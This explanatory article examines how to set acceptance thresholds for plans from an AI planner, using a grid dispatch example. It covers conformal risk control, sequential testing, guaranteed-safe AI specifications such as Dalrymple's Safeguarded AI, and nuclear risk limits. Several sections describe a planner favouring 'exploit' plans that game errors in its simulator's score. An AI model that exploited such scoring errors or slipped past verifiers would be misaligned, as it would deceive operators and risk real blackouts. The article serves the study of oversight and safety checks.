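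One of Turner and Tadepalli's theorems covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, so it doesn't cover a rule that also measures power directly. A broader theorem covers any rule whose choice switches from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one under suitable shuffles of the goal. A rule that prefers low-power plans whatever the goal doesn't have to switch this way, so Heitzig's reply is consistent with both theorems. But someone still has to measure power accurately and efficiently, which Heitzig considers a key challenge. If the dispatch operators got that measurement wrong, the planner would have a second proxy score to exploit.

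## How can the number be calibrated when many plans are tried?

Suppose only 1 percent of the planner's schedules are good enough to run. The simulator passes all of those, but it also passes 1 percent of the bad ones. Among 10,000 proposals, 100 are good and pass, and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones pass too. About half of the accepted plans are therefore bad, although the simulator is wrong about fewer than 1 percent of proposals. For 95 percent of accepted plans to be good, the simulator could pass only about one in 1,900 bad plans.

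The risk also depends on how many candidates the operators try:

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one bad plan passes | Chance that a search stopping at the first pass accepts a bad plan | Chance that nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | almost 0% |

Operators who keep every plan that passes and choose among them later will almost certainly have kept a bad one after 1,000 tries. If they stop at the first plan that passes, they can accept at most one bad plan, so the risk of accepting one levels off at about 50 percent.

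Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in computer programming. Language models wrote solutions to short programming tasks, and a solution was accepted if it passed the tests that came with the task. The researchers then ran a much longer set of tests to see which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the original tests. For some of these models, an accepted solution was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

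They also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one that passed. With this penalty, the best limit on attempts was often below 10, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. For weak models and large penalties, the best limit could be zero.

The limit is finite because tasks differ in difficulty. The example above ignores this, so the share of bad plans among those that pass is the same on every draw. Suppose instead that half of all weeks are easy, with 50 percent of schedules good, and half are hard, with one in 1,000 good. The simulator still passes 1 percent of bad schedules. A schedule that passes on the first draw is good 97 percent of the time. But ten failures in a row almost never happen in an easy week, so a schedule that passes on the eleventh draw is good only 13 percent of the time.

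### Choosing a cutoff from labelled plans

If the operators can find out which of a sample of plans are truly good, they can set the cutoff from data. Researchers on selective prediction, where a model answers only the questions it is likely to get right, use a procedure like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the planner's proposals and label each one good or bad.
2. Sort them by score.
3. For each possible cutoff, calculate the accuracy, which is the share of passing plans that are good.
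4. Choose the lowest cutoff at which the accuracy reaches the target.
5. Report the coverage, which is the share of all proposals that pass.
6. Measure accuracy and coverage again on new labelled plans.

In the earlier dispatch example, suppose a schedule is good if it truly beats the status quo by at least 5 points. With plenty of labels, a target accuracy of 75 percent gives a cutoff of 2.3 and a coverage of 41 percent. Accuracy peaks at 99.7 percent at a cutoff of 5, then falls at higher cutoffs as exploits make up more of the accepted plans. The cutoff of 2.3 has an expected true value of 7.0 points, compared with 9.0 at the best cutoff, because accuracy, like win rate, doesn't reflect how bad an error is.

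Step 6 matters because step 4 favours cutoffs that got lucky in the sample. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, ran the procedure on medical exam questions, using the confidence that a language model stated with each answer as the score. Answering everything, the models were right 57 to 59 percent of the time. The researchers set a target of 75 percent, chose a cutoff for each training method on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 new ones:

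| Training method | Accuracy when choosing the cutoff | Accuracy on new questions | Coverage on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct answers only | 66.6% (never reached the target) | not tested | not tested |
| Also rewards realistic confidence | 81.0% | 72.2% | 1.4% |
| Rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones | 78.9% | 78.9% | 3.0% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that only the ranking method met the target with reasonable coverage, but the samples are too small to settle this. A coverage of 1.4 percent is 18 questions. The model got 13 of them right, and one more correct answer would have put it above 75 percent. The ranking method answered 38 questions and got 30 right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64 to 89 percent. A strict target leaves few accepted cases to measure, even when the labeled set is large, so checking it takes far more labels.

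Their distinction between realistic confidence and good ranking is more secure. A model that assigns 58 percent confidence to every answer may be perfectly realistic, but no cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Stretching or compressing the scores doesn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Conformal risk control

A cutoff chosen from a sample needs an allowance for the sample's luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give one that works for any sample size and any distribution. Let $L_i(c)$ be the loss from calibration case $i$ if the cutoff is $c$. The loss can be at most $B$, and it must never increase when the cutoff rises. For a target $\alpha$, the rule is to choose the lowest $c$ for which

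$$\frac{L_1(c) + \dots + L_n(c) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ comes from assuming the worst possible loss on the next, unseen case. The expected loss on that case is then at most $\alpha$.

For the grid, the loss could be 1 if a schedule is bad and passes, and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled schedules and a target of 1 percent, the operators choose the lowest cutoff that lets through no more than 9 bad ones, since $(9+1)/1000$ is 1 percent. With fewer than 99 labelled schedules, the $B$ term alone exceeds the target, so the rule accepts no schedules. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 labelled schedules.

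The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely. If the operators could see all $n+1$ cases in shuffled order, they could pick a cutoff with an average loss of at most $\alpha$. The next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most $\alpha$. The actual rule counts the unseen next case as having the largest possible loss, so its cutoff is at least as high as the one they would pick, and a higher cutoff can't increase the loss.

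The guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as new cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10 percent limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

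For an AI planner, the bigger difficulty is that the guarantee applies to the next random proposal, but the operators run a plan selected by a search. In the example that opened this section, only 0.99 percent of proposals are both bad and accepted, so conformal risk control with a target of 1 percent could approve a check even though about half the plans it accepts are bad. If 2 percent of proposals pass, the operators would need a target of about 0.1 percent to keep bad plans below 5 percent of accepted ones.

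Another way to deal with selection is to treat a whole search as one case. The operators fix the bar, run trial searches and label the plan that each one accepts. They then use conformal risk control to set the limit on draws. The loss meets the method's condition because shortening a search can remove a bad acceptance but never create one. In the opening example, keeping bad acceptances below 5 percent of weeks would limit the search to about five draws. The search would then find a good plan in only about 5 percent of weeks, so the operators would know that the planner is poor.

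Calibrating the cutoff itself on whole searches is harder. Raising the cutoff can make a search skip a good plan and accept a bad one later, so the loss may go up. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise with the cutoff, the expected loss under their rule can get arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops the requirement that the loss never rise with the cutoff and instead requires stability, which roughly means that no single calibration case has much influence on the chosen cutoff.

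### When the planner changes

A new planner also breaks exchangeability, because its proposals come from a different distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about robot controllers, where a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next and needs an added margin for the difference between them. If a retrained dispatch planner produced exploits once in 100 draws instead of once in 1,000, a guarantee of 1 percent could weaken to 1.9 percent before any search began.

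*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by reweighting old data. If past dispatchers relied on imports in 10 percent of schedules and the new planner does so in 30 percent, each past schedule that relied on imports counts three times. This works because the operators know how the planner's choices differ from the dispatchers', even if they don't know what those choices will lead to.

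The method then limits how far the new policy $\pi_t$ can move from a safe policy $\pi_0$. The deployed policy is proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi_t(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big),$$

so a small $\beta$ keeps it close to the safe policy. The cap resembles the factor of $1/q$ in a quantilizer, but here calibration data determine its size. Prinster and colleagues start from the smallest $\beta$ and raise it until the reweighted loss, with an allowance for the unseen case, would exceed the target. They avoid simply testing every policy and taking the most ambitious one that looks safe, because that favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

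In a test on designing artificial sequences, more than 80 percent of the model's proposals soon broke the constraints when violations had no limit. The method kept violations near the chosen limit, and limits above 60 percent led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Most grid operators would not accept a 60 percent failure rate. The guarantee assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

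A procedure can have an expected risk of 1 percent even if it picks a policy with a 10 percent risk one time in ten, as long as it picks a perfectly safe policy the other nine times. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) instead aim to keep the chosen policy's risk below the limit with high probability. Checking each candidate separately isn't enough for this. If the operators compare 20 settings, and each estimate has an independent 5 percent chance of understating the risk too much, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent.

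Guo and colleagues therefore add a margin that covers the largest underestimate across all the candidates with probability $1-\delta$, and keep only the candidates that still meet the limit. The operators can then choose any of these for any reason. In practice the margin must be simulated, so the guarantee becomes exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

### Planning for a set of outcomes

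If the uncertainty is about the world instead of the plans, trying many plans needn't weaken the guarantee. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider a decision-maker who wants a "utility certificate", a level of utility that the chosen action will reach with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Conformal prediction supplies a set of outcomes that contains the true one with that probability, and the decision-maker picks the action with the best worst-case result within the set.

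For example, a forecast might say with 95 percent confidence that next week will be either mild or cold. Schedule A saves 20 points if it is mild but loses 5 if it is cold, while schedule B saves 12 if it is mild and 6 if it is cold. The operators choose B because its worst case is better, and they can compare its certificate of 6 points with their threshold. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best possible certificates always take this form, given well-designed sets. They recommend forecasts with accurate probabilities for someone who wants the highest average instead.

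The certificate holds however many schedules the planner proposes, because if the weather is in the set, every schedule does at least as well as its worst case in the set. But this requires the simulator to predict correctly what each schedule does in each kind of weather, which it doesn't for exploit plans. The certificate also doesn't cover the other 5 percent of weeks. If a storm has a 4 percent chance and falls outside the set, a schedule could have a certificate of 6 points and still black out the city in every storm.

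### Checking after every draw

Most statistical tests assume that someone fixes the sample size in advance. If the operators look at the data after every draw and stop as soon as the result looks convincing, chance is more likely to mislead them. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that lets them check as often as they like. It works like a gambler's wealth in a game where the gambler can't expect to profit if the claim under test is false.

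To test the claim that fewer than 5 percent of accepted plans are bad, the operators start with 1 unit of wealth and audit accepted plans one at a time, multiplying their wealth by 1.05 for a good plan and by 0.05 for a bad one. If exactly 5 percent of plans are bad, the average multiplier is $0.95 \times 1.05 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1$, and if more are bad it is lower. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. So when the wealth reaches 20, the operators can accept the claim with 95 percent confidence.

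With no bad plans, that takes 62 audits, compared with 59 for a test with a fixed sample size, so being able to stop at any time adds only three audits. A single bad plan removes most of the wealth, although smaller bets would reduce that loss. Rare disasters remain difficult to test for, because showing in this way that fewer than one plan in 1,000 causes a blackout takes 2,998 good weeks in a row, or about 58 years.

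Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, use e-processes to decide when a language model has answered a question enough times. Their rule, E-RWSC, stops sampling when it can certify that one final answer has more than a 50 percent chance of appearing in each new response. Abraham Wald's classical test also allows checks after every draw, but it requires hypotheses fixed in advance, and here the leading answer can change during sampling.

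E-RWSC keeps a separate account for every answer. After answer $a$ first appears, its wealth is

$$E_n^{(a)} = \prod_i \big(1 + \lambda_i (X_i - \tfrac12)\big),$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if response $i$ gives that answer and 0 if not, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda_i = 1$, each agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each disagreement halves it. The $j$th answer to appear needs a wealth of $j(j+1)/\alpha$, so later answers face higher bars. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first answer needs 20, or eight agreements in a row. These bars keep the total chance of ever certifying an answer without a majority below $\alpha$, however many answers turn up.

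A reward model affects only the size of the bets, so if its scores are wrong, certification takes longer but the guarantee still holds. When an answer's true probability is $\theta$, the number of responses needed is roughly $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the KL divergence between $\theta$ and one half. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about 6 responses if $\theta$ is 0.9 and 114 if it is 0.6.

Singh and Chowdhury compared stopping rules on 500 mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. In the table, ConSol and SPRT-RWSC use versions of Wald's test, and CITE is another method with a guarantee:

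| Method | Accuracy, limit of 24 | Average responses | Accuracy, limit of 512 | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 71.0% | 24 | 69.8% | 512 |
| ConSol | 75.4% | 8.0 | 74.8% | 12.3 |
| SPRT-RWSC | 74.6% | 13.2 | 76.4% | 18.1 |
| CITE | 75.4% | 21.7 | 77.4% | 124.9 |
| E-RWSC | 74.4% | 15.6 | 78.0% | 196.1 |

E-RWSC clearly beats best-of-$n$, but its advantage over the other stopping rules is less clear. With a limit of 24, ConSol was more accurate than E-RWSC and used about half as many responses. With a limit of 512, E-RWSC was the most accurate, but SPRT-RWSC came within 1.6 points using less than a tenth as many responses.

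E-RWSC adds a way to tell its reliable answers from the rest. With the higher limit, it certified 65 percent of its answers, and 94.5 percent of those were correct. The uncertified answers must have been correct only about 47 percent of the time. CITE certified answers to 86 percent of the questions, and 83.7 percent of those were correct. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from CITE's higher coverage.

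A certificate of this kind shows that the model gives an answer consistently, not that the answer is correct. Singh and Chowdhury found almost no false certificates by their own definition, yet 5.5 percent of certified answers were wrong. A planner that kept proposing the same exploit would quickly get a certificate for it. The grid operators would do better to bet on audited results, as in the example with 5 percent of bad plans.

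### Learning what counts as good

Labels are still necessary when nobody can write down the true standard. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when labelled examples are enough to learn it. In their model, each response is either good or bad, and the true standard belongs to a known class of standards. For every prompt, the reference model gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner sees sets of $k$ responses with the good ones marked, and must then pick a good response from a new, unmarked set.

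The set has to contain a good response in the first place, and

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

responses are enough to ensure this with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If 1 percent of schedules are good, 300 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one, whereas 100 draws give only 63 percent.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can find the good response from a finite number of examples if and only if a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which there exist $d$ pairs of responses, each with its prompt, where any choice of one good and one bad response in each pair fits some standard in the class. Knowing the good response in some of these pairs may reveal nothing about the others.

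If the operators know that a schedule is good if it has enough spare capacity, but don't know how much is enough, the dimension is zero. The schedule with more spare capacity can't be the only bad one in a pair, so the learner can choose the schedule with the most. If the operators are considering 1,000 possible standards, the dimension is at most 9, because ten pairs would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different standards. If any pattern of good and bad schedules is possible, the dimension is infinite and no finite number of examples is guaranteed to be enough.

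When the dimension is finite, the learner trains a comparator that predicts which of two responses is better, then runs a tournament among the candidates. Because each training example is a whole set of candidates, the guarantee already accounts for selecting among many plans. However, it doesn't reflect how bad an error is either, and it assumes the true standard is in the class. Like best-of-$n$, a tournament returns a winner even when every proposed schedule is bad, so the operators would need a separate threshold to reject it.

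## How do guaranteed-safe AI designs set the bar?

A guaranteed-safe design accepts a plan only if someone can prove that the plan is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues combines the world model, safety specification and verifier described earlier. If the verifier proves that plan $p$ violates the specification with probability at most $b(p)$, the operators accept the plan when

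$$b(p) \le \varepsilon.$$

Guaranteed-safe AI designs apply a safety ceiling to a proven bound on a plan's risk instead of an estimate. A schedule whose real blackout risk is one in 100,000 still fails a ceiling of one in 10,000 if the best available proof shows only that the risk is below one in 1,000.

Guaranteed-safe AI designs satisfice on safety. A plan must be able to satisfy the specification completely, which rules out scores with no upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition to "relieve optimisation pressure". Once a plan reaches the upper limit, the planner gains nothing by searching for a higher safety score, so it has no incentive to look for errors in that score.

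Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation, but they don't propose a value for $\varepsilon$. One way to express such criteria is a societal risk curve, which limits how often events of each size may happen. For the grid, it might allow a blackout of 1,000 homes once in 10 years but a citywide blackout only once in 1,000 years.

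Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, where a certain level of performance triggers extra safeguards. Capability serves as a proxy for risk, so companies don't have to state a probability of harm.

### What the proof depends on

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much is left unchecked. A level 7 verifier would cover every case if it ran forever, but it provides no measure of its progress.

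Even a perfect proof guarantees safety only to the extent that the world model is accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification over $n$ steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. A weekly schedule has 168 hourly steps. If the model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong each hour, the operators can be sure only that the risk of violating the specification is below 0.17 percent, which is 17 times a ceiling of one in 10,000. To meet that ceiling, the model's chance of error would have to be below about one in 1.7 million per hour.

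The exploit plans in the dispatch example are a harder case because they depend on an error in the simulator. If the verifier used the same simulator as its world model, it would prove the exploits were safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to be cautious. Where nobody knows how something behaves, the model can list everything it might do, and the verifier must check the plan against each possibility. The operators' records cover only coal units that restart twice a year, so the model could allow for any outcome, including failure, when a unit restarts every night. The verifier would then reject the exploits, but it would also reject any good schedule that relied on frequent restarts.

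### The example specification, clause by clause

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification with a number in it. The document is the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious technical projects. In slightly simplified notation, the specification is

$$\Pr_{\omega}\Big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v(\text{nothing},\omega)\Big] < 10^{-4}.$$

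Its parts have the following meanings:

- $\omega$ stands for everything the operators don't know, such as the weather and which machines will break down. The probability is taken over all of these possibilities.
- $\exists v$ means that there is at least one person $v$ for whom the rest is true.
- $\text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI},\omega)$ means that this person comes to harm when the AI system is in control.
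- $\neg\,\text{Harmed}_v(\text{nothing},\omega)$ means that the same person, in the same circumstances, would not have come to harm if the AI had done nothing.
- $10^{-4}$ is the ceiling, one in 10,000.

The specification therefore combines a fixed ceiling with a do-nothing baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also gives an example of a limit on how much an AI system may increase a risk. But Dalrymple's specification compares the two worlds person by person instead of subtracting one total risk from another.

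Suppose a plan is certain to save a hundred people who would otherwise die and certain to kill one person who would otherwise live. The condition in brackets is true whatever $\omega$ is, so its probability is 1, which is 10,000 times the limit. The plan would still fail if it saved a million people. A vaccination campaign could fail in the same way. If a vaccine seriously harmed one recipient in a million, a campaign that reached ten million people would almost certainly harm someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Some people would want an AI system to follow a rule this strict, because it would stop the system from deciding for itself whose life to trade for whose.

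The formula doesn't count someone who would be harmed under both the baseline and the AI. An exploit plan that blacks out the city therefore passes if "nothing" means that no power station runs, but fails if "nothing" means that the dispatchers' usual schedule runs. Because the formula treats harm as yes-or-no, it also doesn't count a person who would have broken an arm under the baseline but dies under the AI.

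The number of victims doesn't affect whether a plan passes. A plan passes if it has a one in 20,000 chance of killing everyone in the city, but fails if it has a one in 5,000 chance of injuring one engineer.

A plan can also exceed the ceiling while making everyone safer on average. Suppose the usual schedule causes a blackout in one week out of 1,000, and a new schedule would cause one in 2,000. If the new schedule causes blackouts only in weeks when the old one would have too, it harms nobody new and passes easily. If the two always cause blackouts in different weeks, the new schedule has a one in 2,000 chance of harming people who would otherwise have been safe, five times the ceiling. The operators can't run the same week under both schedules to find out which is true, so they have to rely on the world model.

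Averaging over the unknowns can also hide dangerous conditions. If a schedule has a blackout risk of one in 100,000 in ordinary weeks and one in 1,000 in stormy weeks, the average depends on how common storms are. With 5 percent of weeks stormy, it is about 6 in 100,000, which is below the ceiling. Dalrymple says he would prefer a guarantee that holds for every plausible starting condition. Under that stricter rule, the operators couldn't run this schedule when a storm was on its way.

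### Ten thousand plans at the limit

A risk of one in 10,000 sounds small, but an AI planner may produce a great many plans. If 10,000 independent plans each sit exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one causes such a harm is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

So the ceiling means little until the operators decide what it applies to. The table shows what happens if the dispatch planner always works at the limit:

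| The ceiling applies to | Plans per year | Chance of at least one harm per year | Ceiling per plan for a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of operation | 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A weekly schedule | 52 | 0.5% | 1 in 520,000 |
| An hourly schedule | 8,760 | 58% | 1 in 88 million |
| A five-minute schedule | 105,120 | over 99.9% | 1 in 1.1 billion |

These figures assume that the plans fail independently. If they all share one flaw, the chance of any harm stays at one in 10,000, but if that flaw causes harm, every plan fails. If no two plans can fail in the same circumstances, harm is certain across 10,000 plans. The expected number of harmful plans is one in all three cases.

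Dalrymple's formula applies to a controller, not a single plan, so the natural unit is everything the controller does while it operates. But the example doesn't specify a time period, and one in 10,000 per day is a much weaker guarantee than one in 10,000 per decade.

Operators could also meet a ceiling by dividing a risky plan into many small ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain, has a rule against a similar trick. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) tells plant designers not to subdivide similar faults to avoid the requirements for safety equipment. Designers who group faults must add up their frequencies and treat the group as being as serious as its worst fault. ONR also wants no single type of accident to contribute a tenth or more of the total risk. For the grid, the equivalent would be a ceiling on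 the year's total risk, with each schedule using up part of it.

### A different test for usefulness

An AI that does nothing always passes the example specification, because the two worlds in the formula are then identical and nobody can come to harm in one but not the other. The programme therefore needed other ways to decide whether an AI system was worth using, and Dalrymple's thesis includes two.

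The first is a comparison with existing methods. The programme aimed to show an AI system that improved on both the performance and the robustness of current operations in at least one field. Balancing electricity grids was one suggestion. One criterion for choosing a field was that it already had a predictor or controller to compare with. The cutoff is therefore relative to a baseline, which is the current system rather than inaction.

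The second is a go/no-go decision before each deployment. Groups of affected people would deliberate about acceptable risks, and the decision would use the proven bounds to ensure that "benefits exceed risks in expectation". The plan that saves a hundred people and kills one would easily pass this test, even though it fails the specification.

The dispatch example shows why the programme would want both. Suppose a schedule saves 20 points unless it causes a blackout, which costs 1,000 points. Its expected benefit is positive as long as the blackout risk is below about 2 percent, nearly 200 times the ceiling. At the ceiling, the expected loss from a blackout is only 0.1 points, or 2,000 dollars, so almost any saving outweighs it. Preventing blackouts therefore depends almost entirely on the ceiling, while the other two tests reject schedules that are safe but useless.

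### What changed by 2026

A later revision of the thesis by Dalrymple (2024) relaxed the standard of proof to also accept estimates that are guaranteed to converge on the true value only with unlimited computation, provided that the method includes adversarial training. This corresponds to verifier levels 7 to 9, and level 7 is below the minimum that Dalrymple and colleagues set for a strong guarantee. An operator could therefore have an estimate of one in 10,000 when making a decision without knowing how far it was from the true value.

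Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She keeps the structure of the example specification, an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but drops the figure of one in 10,000. She also keeps the plan for affected groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and adds that the methods should work when information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete.

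The rest of the programme changed much more. The programme cancelled its machine learning area, which was supposed to train a controller that was provably safe and better than uncertified ones, and moved the 18 million pounds to software tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and gave 22 million pounds to eight cybersecurity projects. Existing projects on physical systems continue until their scheduled end.

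Ammann's two reasons are that AI had progressed faster than the programme expected and that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks had become less likely. Fast progress made the cybersecurity work more urgent, and formal proof has already worked there. In an earlier American defence programme, formally verified software withstood expert attackers' tests on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

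The change probably means that the example specification will get less testing. A proof that a cryptographic program does what its designers intended usually doesn't require calculating a probability of harm or comparing outcomes with a do-nothing world. The difficult parts of the specification, such as deciding what counts as harm and what would have happened otherwise, matter most in physical systems like the grid.

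### Would a cautious specification stop everything?

Since nobody has a complete definition of harm, a careful designer might require a plan to be safe under many candidate definitions at once. One critic objected that the AI system would then probably either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path is least harmful under those definitions. That path might not be good, because the definitions describe what to avoid and leave out most of what people want.

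Paralysis could arise because fewer schedules pass as definitions are added. If each definition independently rejects 10 percent of schedules, about 12 percent pass all the definitions when there are 20, and only about one in 38,000 does when there are 100. Real definitions would more often reject the same schedules, so the share that passes would fall more slowly.

Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the approach to fail, but said people could probably specify some valuable tasks without causing paralysis. His example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that speak to people only from a tightly structured script. He accepted that such tasks would not end the period of greatest danger from AI.

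On the second worry, he argued that locking the world into one path goes much further than a reasonable limit on risk requires, such as one catastrophe per thousand years. He suggested penalising the AI for making anything predictable beyond the goal itself. The designers would take the range of outcomes that might otherwise occur, keep only those in which the goal is met, and penalise the AI for departing from that range. (First-acceptable-plan search filters a planner's proposals in much the same way.)

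Suppose the goal is to save 9 points, and factories close in only 1 percent of the weeks that would naturally reach it. A planner that always closed the factories to reach the goal would get a large penalty. Dalrymple also proposed goals that cover only a limited period, so the AI has no reason to control what happens afterwards.

The critic was not persuaded, arguing that a limit of one catastrophe per thousand years has the same problem, because many ways of avoiding catastrophe, as the specification defines it, could be very unpleasant to live in. The penalty would also discourage the AI from securing the many things that people want to stay predictable but that no specification mentions. And a goal with a time limit gives no assurance about what happens afterward.

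For a narrow task like dispatch, Dalrymple's reply seems good enough. Doing nothing has an obvious cost, the operators can set a separate bar for usefulness, and a rejected plan needn't bring the grid to a halt. His thesis describes a design for the last of these, in which a simple backup controller stands by:

1. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards.
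2. If the check succeeds, the action goes ahead.
3. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The previous check has already shown that it can recover from the current state.

This would help with the reservoir example, where each day's release looks harmless but seven in a row cause a blackout. The check would stop the first release that left the backup with too little water. For an AI system with broad influence over society, the critic's objection is much harder to answer, because there is no agreed backup and no short list of what people want to keep.

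### Two limits instead of one

In British nuclear regulation, a risk above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a plant may operate if its owner has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach came from a public inquiry, which is at least a partial example of collective deliberation. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B power station recommended guidelines on tolerable risk, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (1988) then published them.

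ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats a safety measure as reasonably practicable, and so required of the owner, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10. Suppose a dispatch schedule has a blackout risk of 5 in 100,000, extra spare capacity would reduce this to 1 in 100,000, and a blackout costs 20 million dollars. The reduction is worth 800 dollars on average, so with a factor of 10 the operators should pay up to 8,000 dollars for it. Under a single ceiling of 1 in 10,000, they wouldn't have to pay anything because the original schedule already passes.

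The nuclear figure of one in 10,000 is not comparable with the figure in Dalrymple's specification. Ziosi and colleagues give the nuclear limits per plant-year, but ONR measures the risk to an individual, usually a hypothetical member of the public with the greatest exposure, such as someone living at the edge of the site. Dalrymple's ceiling applies to the chance that anyone comes to harm. If a million people each had an independent one in a million risk of death, each person's risk would be at the broadly acceptable limit, but the chance of at least one death would be 63 percent.

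Individual limits have the opposite weakness, since they don't distinguish one accident that kills a thousand people from a thousand accidents that each kill one. ONR therefore has a separate target for accidents that could kill 100 people or more. Dalrymple's example has no equivalent, although a societal risk curve would provide one.

ONR also doesn't rely entirely on calculated probabilities. For the most hazardous plants, it expects owners to consider that their analysis may be wrong or incomplete, and to plan for severe accidents even when they calculate that these are extremely unlikely. Operators of a certified AI planner could likewise prepare for a blackout even if the proof implies that one will almost never happen.

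An article from the AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against taking the comparison with nuclear power and aviation too far. ONR's own rules give a reason for caution. It doesn't use numerical risk limits for security, because an intelligent attacker acts deliberately and engineers can't estimate the chance of an attack as they would the failure rate of a pump. A planner can raise the same difficulty without intending any harm, because its search for high scores favours plans that exploit rare weaknesses in the simulator.

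## What happens to each kind of bar when conditions change?

In the dispatch example, three rules accept nearly the same schedules: a fixed cutoff of 12.8, a required improvement of 12.8 over a status quo of zero, and a percentile rule that accepts the top 10 percent of the planner's current proposals. About 1 percent of the accepted schedules are exploits, and the expected true value of an accepted schedule is about 7.5 points. Once conditions change, the three rules accept different schedules.

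The table changes one condition at a time and keeps each rule's threshold the same. Each entry is the expected result for the week, in points worth 20,000 dollars each. The planner stops at the first acceptable schedule, and the dispatchers run the status quo if 100 proposals fail. The last column shows the results when each proposal is ranked against a frozen set of past schedules with the same mix as the original proposals.

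| Change | Fixed cutoff of 12.8 | Status quo plus 12.8 | Top 10% of current proposals | Top 10% of a frozen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Better proposals (mean 10) | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Worse proposals (mean −20) | −92 | −92 | −12 | −92 |
| Status quo falls to −30 | 7.5 | −0.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Status quo rises to 15 | 7.5 | −66 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Exploits ten times as common | −76 | −76 | −84 | −77 |
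| Every score halved | −63 | −63 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

### Better and worse proposals

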